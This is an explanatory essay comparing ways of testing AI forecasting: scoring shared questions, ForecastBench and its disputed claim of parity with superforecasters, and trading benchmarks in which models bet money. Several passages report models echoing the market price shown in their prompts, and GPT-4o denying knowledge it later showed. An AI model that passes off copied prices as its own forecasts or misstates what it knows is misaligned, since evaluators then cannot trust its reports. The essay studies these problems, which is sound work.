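The result of a betting test depends on the opponent as well as on the AI system. If the opponent wins little, either the system forecast well or the opponent knew too little. Two systems that faced different opponents also did not take the same test. Researchers who prefer question sets would remove the opponent, ask every system the same questions, and apply a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, once they know the answers.

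### The same questions for every system

A proper scoring rule already rewards honest probabilities, so the test does not need an opponent to punish exaggeration. The rule also penalises every error, including those a betting opponent would miss.

An examiner cannot tell from one Brier score how much of it comes from bad forecasting and how much from events that nobody could have predicted. When two systems answer the same questions, the unpredictable part is the same for both, so it cancels out of the expected difference between their scores.

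Shared questions also reduce the effect of luck. Suppose one system gives an event a probability of 0.70 and another gives it 0.60. The first system's score is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, a change of 0.40. The second's is 0.16 or 0.36, a change of 0.20. On a shared question, these changes partly cancel, so the difference between the scores changes by only 0.20, which is 0.04 when squared. On separate questions, the changes are independent, so their squares add up to 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. Comparing the systems on shared questions therefore takes a fifth as many questions for the same precision.

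Once a benchmark's owners publish the forecasts and outcomes, anyone can also repeat the scoring, use a different rule, or score only some of the questions. By contrast, a human trader, or an adversary that learns from each attempt, will not make the same bets twice. After someone has written the questions, testing another system takes little more than running it.

### Leaked answers

A static benchmark is useful only while its answers stay hidden. The answers can enter a model's training data, and tests on past events also leak them in less obvious ways. In a 2025 study of forecasting tests, Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set revealed their own answers. The set contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, and some, such as whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, could have resolved that early only if the answer was yes.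 In another set, the figure was at least 10%.

Researchers who test a system on past events usually restrict its searches to older documents, but the results can still reveal what happened later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology still featured prominently, although most of the world heard of it only during the pandemic. A model may also know about events after its stated knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, denied knowing of any meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When told that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date of 15 November, though the researchers allow that it could have guessed. Bets on past events would suffer from the same leaks, because a system that knew the outcomes would post odds that no counterparty could beat.

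A leaderboard can also reward developers for gambling, even if its scoring rule is proper, because honest forecasts give the best expected score but not always the best chance of coming first. Suppose every question depends on an election that either party has a 50% chance of winning. An honest forecaster answers 0.50 to every question and scores 0.25. Someone who picks a winner and answers every question accordingly will score either 0, which is perfect, or 1. Their expected score of 0.50 is worse, but they have an even chance of coming first.

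### Averages that hide repeated failures

A static benchmark stops separating the best systems once they all score near the maximum. Its average can then hide failures that matter to people who rely on a system every day. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured such failures with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants.

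They put each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated the chance that a model would give 16 correct answers in a row if someone asked it all four variants in a group, four times each. On this measure the top five averaged 85.8%. The last column below shows what the figure would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right:

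| Model | One answer right | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

The models did much better than the figures in the last column because their errors were not spread evenly. They failed some questions every time and answered most others correctly every time. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three had 11 between them. A counterparty who found such a question could use it repeatedly against most of the models, although it barely affects their averages.

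Kelly and colleagues found these failures with a question set and a fixed rule, so the fault lies partly in averaging single answers rather than in question sets as such. However, they kept a question only if at least one of a panel of models had failed it, so they had done some of an adversary's work before the scoring began. They published 112 of the questions and kept the other 432 private to limit leaks.

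### How ForecastBench works

Defenders of question sets answer the problem of leaks with live benchmarks, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, and *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) explains the changes the institute made in 2025.

Every two weeks the benchmark releases 500 questions. Half are data questions, which a program generates from regularly updated data on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. One asks whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from the forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. An example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Systems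 forecast the answers to data questions for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

The institute keeps two leaderboards. On the baseline board, models work without tools or market prices. The tournament board allows any method, and the prompt for each market question includes the market's forecast from about ten days before the deadline. A new system appears on either board only after 50 days, so that enough of its questions can resolve.

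Systems that join at different times answer different questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the market price was 0.80, the forecaster gave 0.90 and the event happened, the adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. If the event did not happen, it is 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. The data questions have no market price, so a statistical model uses all the scores together to estimate how hard each question was and how accurate each forecaster is. It can compare forecasters who have no questions in common. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of GPT-4.5 with human forecasters relied entirely on links through other models.

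Since March 2026 the benchmark has published its results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100

Perfect foresight scores 100 on the index, and forecasting 50% every time scores 50. The Forecasting Research Institute initially described the index as strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that on a single question it reduces to the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The institute conceded the error and explained that the rankings were unaffected, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

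Karger and colleagues ran the human comparison in July 2024, recruiting 39 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) for nine days. Each began by answering 20 random questions from a set of 200. The superforecasters' median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The claim of parity with superforecasters

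In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with news searches. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

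The evidence for parity is only that no statistically significant difference was found. The p-value for the hypothesis of equal accuracy was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest gap in either direction. The institute acknowledged this, and warned that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

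Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already criticised the benchmark in April. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that developers now know how the data questions work and can prepare for them, whereas the superforecasters had no such chance. It also warned against relying on early results. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary board that covers only data questions, but by April three of them had fallen back as more questions resolved.

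After the July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that a single snapshot of people "working largely alone" does not represent superforecasting, which relies on discussion and updating. This is only partly fair, because according to Karger and colleagues, the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts and discuss every question about halfway through the nine days. But they averaged only eight forecasts per question, half of Good Judgment's usual minimum, and could not update them in the following months.

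The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July post as evidence of parity.

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by recruiting professional forecasters for each season of its own contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was far from significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. They still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually. These results support the institute's view that the gap has become small, though the contest uses different questions and people.

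### Why copying the price scores well

Good Judgment also objected that systems might be copying the market. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts. The model gave exactly the market's number on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the market's by a median of half a percentage point.

A system that repeats a market price gets the same Brier score as the market. If the market is accurate, hardly anyone could do better. Many prices are also close to 0 or 1, where a good forecast gets a very low Brier score. For example, a correct price of 0.97 scores about 0.03 on average.

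A bettor who copies the market price as a forecast gains nothing if they have to trade at that price. The stake that matches the Brier score is proportional to the gap between the bettor's forecast and the price. A copied forecast leaves no gap, so the stake and the profit are both zero. If the bettor traded anyway, any profit would depend on the market's error, and the copied price contains no information about it.

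Copying the market price helps an AI system that posts odds for others to bet against. A counterparty can then expect to profit only by having information that the price doesn't reflect. A betting test therefore exposes copying only if the system has to trade against the price it copied.

### A reanalysis of the market questions

In August 2026 the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used the benchmark's public data to calculate what a forecaster would score by copying the price given in the prompt. The published index for market questions adds the market's average Brier score, about 0.077, to a forecaster's adjusted score and converts the sum to a 0–100 scale. Copying the price would score 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system.

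The institute runs its own models with and without the market price, which shows how much the price helps them. Their median score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying the price exactly.

Dominus then tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Dominus repeatedly drew random samples of each entry's questions to estimate how much its average lead or deficit against the market might vary by chance. With so many entries, a few will beat the market by luck, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries did worse than the market and none did better.

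Two entries stood out before the correction: Cassi's system, with a Brier score 0.022 better than the market's (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters, whose score was 0.0173 better (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these uncorrected results deserve attention because other people had singled out both entries in advance. The argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it was already at the top, so luck may have contributed to its selection. But the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions.

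The institute's documents support most of the post's account. Bastani and colleagues confirm that tournament prompts include a market forecast about ten days old, and that the market's Brier score measures the difficulty of market questions. Dominus counts a forecast as a copy if it is within half a percentage point of the price, and wrongly attributes that threshold to the institute, which gave half a point only as GPT-4.5's median deviation. This error has little effect on the argument.

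A more serious problem is that the headline claim doesn't match the test behind it. Dominus writes that the 442 entries scored worse than the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. That price was about ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 on the 3,175 questions where both were available. A system that copied the older price exactly would therefore score 0.0076 worse than the market on those questions, and with enough questions the test could count it as significantly worse. Some of the 527 entries may also have been shown no price, since the institute tests its own models both with and without one.

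The newer price is a reasonable standard for systems that can search the web, because they could have looked it up. The older price is fairer for the others. Dominus found that 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) scored no better than a copy of the older price, although this count doesn't account for chance. The evidence that most entries do worse than copying is therefore strong. The finding that no entry beats the market applies only to the newer price, and some might beat the older one, which is an easier test.

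Dominus also found that published scores from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The average market Brier score had risen by 37% as new questions resolved, and the benchmark adds that average to everyone's adjusted score. In April, someone submitting the latest market price would have scored 76.3, so the best AI system at the time, which scored 75.8, was slightly behind the market.

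*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It measured how much a statistical model's predictions improve when it uses an AI forecast as well as the market price. Across 25 rounds, the AI forecasts improved the logarithmic score by about 0.001, with no sign of an increase over two years. The superforecasters' forecasts improved it by about 0.09 in the only round with available data on individual people.

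A lead in logarithmic score is the rate at which a Kelly bettor's capital grows. If these gains are averages per question and the bettor could trade at the odds implied by the price alone, multiplying the capital by 20 would take about 3,000 questions with the AI forecasts and about 33 with the superforecasters'. The analysis ends with questions from May 2026, so it does not cover the newest systems. AI systems with research tools did somewhat better than models without them, but the analysis describes that result as fragile.

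A little recent evidence suggests that superforecasters can still improve on a market price. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters on the eve of the election, against 0.101 for Polymarket. But there were only 16 races, their results were probably correlated, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison.

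### Question sets and counterparties compared

| | Question set scored by rule | Counterparty who bets |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Known answers spoil static sets. Live questions avoid this, but systems can still copy public forecasts. | Bets on past events have the same problem. Bets on contradictions have no answers to leak. |
| Saturation | Questions become too easy, and someone has to write harder ones. | The counterparty can look for harder questions, but learns nothing more once it stops finding errors. |
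| Repeatability | Anyone can score stored forecasts again. | A fixed program can repeat its bets. People and learning programs will bet differently. |
| Cost | Each extra system costs little, but live questions take weeks or years to resolve and human comparisons are expensive. | Someone has to recruit or build an opponent who knows enough. |
| Coverage | Every question on the list counts, and nothing else does. | The test covers whatever the opponent thinks of trying. |
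| Rare failures | An average dilutes them. Repeated questions can reveal those on the list. | The opponent can return to a failure and raise the stake. |
| Meaning of zero | A Brier score of 0 is perfect foresight. An adjusted score of 0 is a tie with the market. | A profit of 0 means the opponent exploited no errors, perhaps because it knew too little. |

An example from Alexander shows how differently the two methods treat rare failures. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one in September. The squared error on that forecast is 0.90, but among 500 questions it adds only 0.002 to the average. A counterparty who understood AI progress could have ignored the other 499 questions and made 0.95 on every contract. One surprise does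 not prove that the forecast was unreasonable, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

Question sets have an advantage on conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. An examiner can just ask the question, whereas a market has to refund the bets if the condition is not met, which Alexander suggests is one reason such markets are rare. When the institute tried conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. It is now working on tests in a strategy game called Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. This lets them observe both branches, which is impossible in real life with either a market or an ordinary question set.

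### Evidence that would favour each method

The most useful experiment would give the same AI systems both kinds of test. If scores on live questions predicted how much each system later lost to a well-informed counterparty, the opponent would add expense but little information. The case for betting would be stronger if systems with similar scores lost very different amounts, and if the errors a counterparty found in one set of questions recurred in the next. In the study of stock forecasts, coherence varied far more between models than accuracy did, but the counterparty exploited only contradictions.

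Resolving the dispute over parity requires new forecasts from people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time. Some forecasters in each group should not see market prices, so that researchers can tell forecasting ability from copying the market. Both groups should also be able to update their forecasts, since Good Judgment considers updating essential to how superforecasters work.

New questions could also show whether Cassi's lead over the market was luck. Suppose a bettor follows Cassi's forecasts, buying or selling contracts equal to twice the gap between each forecast and the market price. The bettor's profit equals Cassi's lead in accuracy, measured by the Brier score, plus the square of that gap. This holds for actual outcomes as well as expected ones. On the questions that Dominus analysed, the bettor would therefore have made at least 0.022 per question at the newer prices,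 before fees and if the trades had not moved those prices. If the lead is real, the same rule should keep making money on questions that nobody has used to choose the system.

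## Does trading profit measure judgement?

The calculation for Cassi's system assumed a bettor who follows a fixed rule for the size of each bet, pays no fees and never moves the price. An AI system that trades on a real market decides what to bet on, how much to stake and when to sell, and it pays for every trade, so its profit depends on more than its forecasts. Some researchers want to measure forecasting and trading decisions together, because an AI agent in charge of money will have to make the same decisions. Others would score only the forecasts, because profit also depends on other skills and a great deal of luck.

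### Six models trading real money

*Prediction Arena* gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. They could search the web and keep notes, but could not put more than 15% of their account into one market. From 9 February they also traded real money on Polymarket, another exchange. None of them made a profit on either:

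| Model | Return on Kalshi | Share of settled Kalshi positions that won | Return on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0% (no trades) |

The share of winning positions is a poor guide to profit, because someone who buys contracts at 0.10 should expect to lose nine times in ten. GLM-4.7 won less than a third of its settled positions and still lost the least. Grok 4.20 won more than half of its settled positions. It was 15.5% ahead on 6 February, but five days later it lost 9% in a single session when several related positions settled against it.

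On Kalshi, the models could trade in only 29 series of markets, and between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were about the weather. On Polymarket, they could search the whole exchange. *Prediction Arena* reports an average loss of 1.1% on Polymarket, against 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks, and attributes the gap to platform design. The gap is probably smaller, because the account values in the same paper imply an average Kalshi loss of only about 11% between 14 February and 9 March. The models also traded much less on Polymarket, so they had less money at risk.

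Trading costs probably explain part of the Kalshi losses. The gap between the buying and selling price was often 2 to 5 cents, so a model that bought at 50 cents might get only 48 cents if it resold immediately, a loss of 4%. The models sold between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement, so they paid this cost repeatedly, and most of them lost money on those early sales.

### A recreated football season

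*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), from the AI start-up General Reasoning, tested a longer chain of decisions by having AI models bet through a replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) covered an earlier version with eight systems. The current results cover five models, which each played the season five times.

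Before each day's matches, a model saw the fixtures and bookmakers' odds. It could write code, build statistical models from past results and player data, and place bets. It had to place at least one bet each day, though a penny was enough. The table compares each model's average return with its accuracy on the bets it placed. A positive number in the last column means that its logarithmic score was worse than the market's:

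| Model | Average return | Runs ending in bankruptcy | Shortfall in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | none | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | none | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | at least one | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | at least one | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | at least one | 0.080 |

The models rank in the same order by profit as by accuracy, apart from the tie at the top. Grady and colleagues conclude that the models lost money mainly because their forecasts were worse than the market's, and that bad staking made the losses larger. However, the accuracy scores cover only matches the models chose to bet on. A model tends to bet where it disagrees most with the odds, which is also where its errors are likely to be largest. It could therefore match the market's accuracy over the whole season and still be less accurate than the market on the matches it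 bets on.

The staking errors were often failures to carry out a plan. Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking, the rule that maximises long-run growth, but in seven of the 25 runs a model wrote the code for it and never used it when betting. One Kimi K2.5 run had a correct staking function but ended with an accidental bet of 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. A test of forecasts alone would miss this kind of mistake.

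The season ended before the models' training did, so they could remember results of matches they were betting on. During one run, GPT-5.4 noted that it remembered Manchester City's 3–0 win at Burnley, but it still followed its statistical model. Remembering results should have raised profits, so it does not explain the losses.

People did somewhat better. Grady and colleagues gave someone with two years' experience of football modelling a week to develop a strategy, which made 5.1%. An AI researcher who was new to betting lost 4.3%. Each person made only one attempt, at a single season. The winning strategy placed only 39 bets, and by its own probabilities it had a 38% chance of losing money. Luck could also have changed the models' results. When the researchers repeatedly resampled Claude Opus 4.6's daily returns to simulate other seasons, about a third of the simulations made a profit.

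### Similar forecasts, different returns

The forecasts in KellyBench differed enough in quality for profit to rank them. At the 2026 football World Cup, four models made almost the same forecasts, and their profits were far apart. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked each model about a day before each of the 104 matches for the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and for a virtual bet of up to $100. The Brier scores below add up the squared errors on all three outcomes, so they are higher than scores for yes-or-no questions:

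| Forecaster | Brier score | Bets | Total staked | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | 104 | $6,305 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | 55 | $1,471 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 103 | $8,660 | +3.7% |
| Betting market | 0.4688 | | | |
| $100 on every favourite | | 104 | $10,400 | +10.0% |

Claude and Grok differed by 0.0001 in Brier score and by 28 percentage points in return. All four models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, so the difference in return came from which bets they chose and how much they staked. Claude placed 58% of its bets against the market's favourite and tended to stake more when it was less confident, while Grok bet against the favourite only five times.

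Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the market was unprofitable for every model, although Grok's five such bets returned 33%. Favourites also won more often in this tournament than their odds implied, which is a more serious problem. The bookmakers' margin was about 5%, so someone who backed every favourite should have expected to lose about 5%. If each bet had a 60% chance of winning, luck would typically move that result by about 8 percentage points. It would typically move the result of 73 equal bets with a one-in-three chance each, which is roughly Claude's record, by 17 points. A few more upsets could have reversed the ranking.

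Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on Kalshi markets, shows the same weak connection between accuracy and return. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) simulated a one-dollar bet on each market, taking whichever side the model's forecast favoured relative to the price. Over 1,367 events, GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market (0.184 against 0.187) but got back 94.3 cents per dollar. Of five highlighted models, Grok 4 was second on accuracy but fourth on return, with 86.4 cents. Claude Sonnet 4 was third on accuracy and second on return, with 90.9 cents, though the margin of error was 10 cents.

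A baseline that used the market's own prices as its forecasts got back 89.9 cents on the dollar. Its forecasts never differed from the prices, so its loss probably reflects the prices and the betting rule more than anyone's judgement. Compared with that baseline, GPT-5's loss of 5.7 cents is a fairly good result.

### Taking a profit apart

Suppose a trader buys *s* contracts at a market price of *b*, and fees and price gaps add *k* to the cost of each. The event has a true probability *t*, and the outcome *x* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. If the trader holds the contracts to settlement, the profit is exactly

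*s*(*t* − *b*) − *sk* + *s*(*x* − *t*)

The first term is the trader's advantage over the price, the second is the cost of trading, and the third is luck, which averages zero. A good forecast helps the trader buy when *t* is above *b*. The choice of bets determines which events enter the total, the stake multiplies all three terms, and timing affects the price and the cost. If the trader sells early, the sale price replaces *x*.

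**Choice of bets.** Gu and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes, whose true probabilities are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85. The market prices are 0.10, 0.89 and 0.01, and a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.61, 0.39 and 0. The forecaster is very wrong but has a better Brier score than the market. If they bet only on the outcome where they disagree most with the price, they pay 0.10 for a contract worth 0.05. With the same forecast, they could have made a profit by also selling the second contract, which was worth 0.10, at 0.89.

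A forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right can still lose money by staking too much. Suppose they correctly give each event in a series a 55% chance, while the market prices each at 50%. If they bet the Kelly stake, which is 10% of their current money each time, and win the expected 55 of 100 bets, $1,000 becomes about $1,650. If they stake 30% each time, the same 55 wins turn $1,000 into 1,000 × 1.3⁵⁵ × 0.7⁴⁵, or about $198, a loss of about 80%.

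Gu and colleagues measured the effect on real AI forecasts by running the same forecasts through several staking rules. They used archived prices from Kalshi and Polymarket, and assumed that the trades would not have moved those prices. The table works out the returns from the differences they report:

| Source of forecasts | Stake in proportion to the gap between forecast and price | Bet only on the largest gap in each event | Stake less on larger gaps | Full Kelly stake |
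|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +29.0% | −19.3% | −4.6% | −100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +26.7% | −13.2% | −1.8% | +1,247.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +38.9% | +8.8% | −0.3% | −100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | +16.8% | −3.5% | −1.8% | −100.0% |

The models forecast different sets of events, so only comparisons along a row are fair. Fable 5's forecasts could have produced a good profit, a moderate loss or bankruptcy. GPT-5.6 Sol's enormous gain from Kelly staking is not evidence of skill, since the confidence interval also includes a total loss. GPT-5.5 forecast slightly worse than the market but still made money with proportional stakes, because it was on the right side of its disagreements with the market often enough.

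In another experiment, Gu and colleagues invented four forecasters whose Brier scores beat the market's by the same amount but who had different habits, such as rarely straying far from the market price. With proportional stakes, their returns ranged from 37.7% to 48.8%. When all four were worse than the market by the same amount, their losses ranged from 30.4% to 76.8%. Profit therefore depends on how a forecaster distributes its disagreements with the market, even when accuracy and the staking rule are the same.

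**Timing.** Yang and colleagues found that several models forecast more accurately than the market long before an event, but that the market overtook them in the final hours as traders reacted to news. The same model could therefore win or lose depending on when it traded. Someone who plans to sell early needs to predict the next price rather than the event, so part of any profit comes from anticipating other traders. Gu and colleagues used a strategy of this kind in a live trial, adjusting positions every two hours as forecasts and prices changed.

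Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices can make a good forecast unprofitable to trade on. Suppose a forecaster correctly says 0.55 when the midpoint between those prices is 0.50, but the cheapest contract for sale costs 0.54. With a fee of 0.02, they would pay 0.56 for a contract worth 0.55. Their forecast is more accurate than the market price, but their best decision is not to trade. In the live trial, an account that started with $200 paid $26.31 in fees.

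A bad forecaster can profit by luck. Suppose they assign a probability of 0.80 to events whose true probability is 0.50, and buy one contract on each at the fair price of 0.50. After 100 bets, they have a 46% chance of being ahead. They have only about a 0.2% chance of matching or beating the market's Brier score, because at least 65 of the events would have to happen. The Brier score penalises the size of their overconfidence, whereas their profit depends only on how many contracts pay out.

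A few trades strongly affected the return in the live trial. Gemini 3 turned $200 into $360.67 in 26 days, a gain of 80%, but without its three best and three worst trades the gain was 24%. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Kalshi, present the trial as a check that their staking rule can work with real fees and prices, and do not treat the return as reliable evidence of an advantage.

### How many bets separate a 2% edge from luck

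Suppose a trader stakes $1 on each of many independent bets and has a true edge of 2%, meaning an expected profit of 2 cents per bet after costs. At a price of 0.50, this requires a 51% chance of winning. Each bet returns either $2 or nothing, so its result typically differs from the average by about $1, or 50 times the edge.

Expected profit grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. After *n* bets, the trader's expected profit is 0.02*n* dollars, give or take √*n* dollars. After 100 bets, that is $2 give or take $10, and the trader has about a 38% chance of being behind. After 1,000 bets, the chance is still about 25%.

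A common standard for a test is that it should wrongly credit a trader who has no edge only 5% of the time, and recognise a real edge 80% of the time. To meet it, the expected profit must be about 2.49 times the typical effect of luck. The number of bets is therefore (2.49/0.02)², multiplied by the variance of the return on one dollar:

| Price of each contract | Chance of winning with a 2% edge | Bets needed |
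|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.2% | about 142,000 |
| 0.50 | 51.0% | about 15,500 |
| 0.90 | 91.8% | about 1,400 |

An edge takes fewer bets to detect when the events are likely, because the results vary less. Larger edges are also much easier to detect, and at a price of 0.50, a 10% edge takes about 600 bets. Real trading often takes more, because a trader who varies their stakes or bets on related events has fewer independent results than trades. *Prediction Arena*'s six models made 2,916 trades on Kalshi in total but settled only 700 positions, many of them presumably on the same weather events.

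Comparing several traders makes luck more misleading. If six traders with no edge and no costs each placed 100 independent bets, at least one would almost certainly finish ahead, and an examiner who singled out the winner would be rewarding chance. Large losses are easier to interpret, because a model that repeatedly loses most of its money, as Kimi K2.5 did, is making errors that a counterparty could exploit, even if it isn't clear which ones.

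### Scoring against the price

*Foresight Arena* argues that a benchmark should avoid most of these complications by not letting the AI systems trade. Each system submits a sealed probability for every question before a deadline. The benchmark records the market price at that moment, waits for the outcome, and calculates

Alpha Score = (*b* − *x*)² − (*p* − *x*)²

where *b* is the price and *p* the forecast. This is the system's lead over the market in Brier score, which ForecastBench also calculates for market questions, but with the opposite sign. Copying the price scores exactly zero every time. A system can't improve its expected score by staking more, choosing easier questions or trading at a better moment, and it pays no fees.

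The paper estimates that a test needs about 350 forecasts to detect a true Alpha Score of 0.02, by the same standard of 5% false alarms and 80% detection. This assumes that each event has a near-even chance of happening and that forecasts typically differ from the price by 0.15. To detect an Alpha Score of 0.01, it needs about 1,400 forecasts.

These numbers are much smaller than the 15,500 bets above, mainly because an Alpha Score of 0.02 is a very large advantage. If the price is 0.50 and the forecast is 0.65, a bettor who stakes in proportion to the gap buys 0.3 contracts for 0.15. The identity that links profit to accuracy gives an expected profit equal to the Alpha Score plus the square of the gap, 0.02 + 0.0225 = 0.0425, which is a 28% return on the money staked.

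About 70 such bets would be enough to show that the bettor makes money. Showing that they forecast better than the market takes more bets because it is a stricter claim. With a price of 0.50 and a forecast of 0.65, the bettor makes a profit before costs if the true probability is above 0.50, but gets a positive Alpha Score only if it is above 0.575.

The identity also shows that Alpha Scores contain as much luck as profits from proportional stakes. The two differ by the square of the gap between forecast and price, which the examiner knows before the event, so the difference adds no luck. The Alpha Score removes the freedom to choose bets and stakes, but a small advantage is still hard to detect by either method. *Foresight Arena* simulated three forecasters with more information than the market. Their Alpha Scores averaged 0.003 to 0.005 over about 350 forecasts, and none had a statistically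 significant lead.

### Whether staking is part of judgement

Those who prefer trading reply that a good decision-maker needs to know how far to trust a forecast. *Prediction Arena* argues that profit rewards a model for being right where the crowd is wrong. Grady and colleagues observe that a model more accurate than the public's can still lead to ruin if it misjudges its advantage on some bets. They consider the gap between describing a correct strategy and carrying it out one of the main things to measure.

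This reply is strongest for AI agents that will control money or other resources. A company that asks an agent to buy supplies will lose money if the agent commits too much to one deal, even if it forecasts prices well. An adversary could also exploit this tendency by offering large deals whenever it knows more than the agent. A test that excluded stakes would miss this fault.

The case for using trading profit to measure judgement is weaker for AI systems that only give advice. A doctor who reads a system's estimate of a patient's risk doesn't need its opinion on bet sizes. Trading on a prediction exchange also takes skills that are useful mostly to traders, such as knowing when a thin market will fill an order or how other traders will react to a headline, so it differs from good decision-making in general.

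KellyBench also suggests that stakes and forecasts improve together, which makes it less objectionable to measure both with a single number. Professionals from betting funds helped write a 52-point checklist for judging each strategy, covering statistical modelling as well as staking. Runs that scored higher on it tended to lose less. When Grady and colleagues showed the checklist to Claude Opus 4.6, its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. But this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better forecasts rather than better stakes.

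### Losing to the price and adding to it

Both profit and the Alpha Score test whether a forecaster can beat the market on its own. A forecaster can fail that test and still have information that the market price does not reflect. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several AI agents each search the news and forecast the same question. Another agent identifies where they disagree and searches again to resolve the differences. A final statistical step corrects the models' tendency to stay too close to 50%.

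On 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market price, but its forecasts combined with the price were more accurate than the price alone.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the market's errors have an average square of 0.01, the AI system's have an average square of 0.02, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. The best combination gives the market two thirds of the weight and the AI system one third. Its average squared error is

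(2/3)² × 0.01 + (1/3)² × 0.02 = 0.0067

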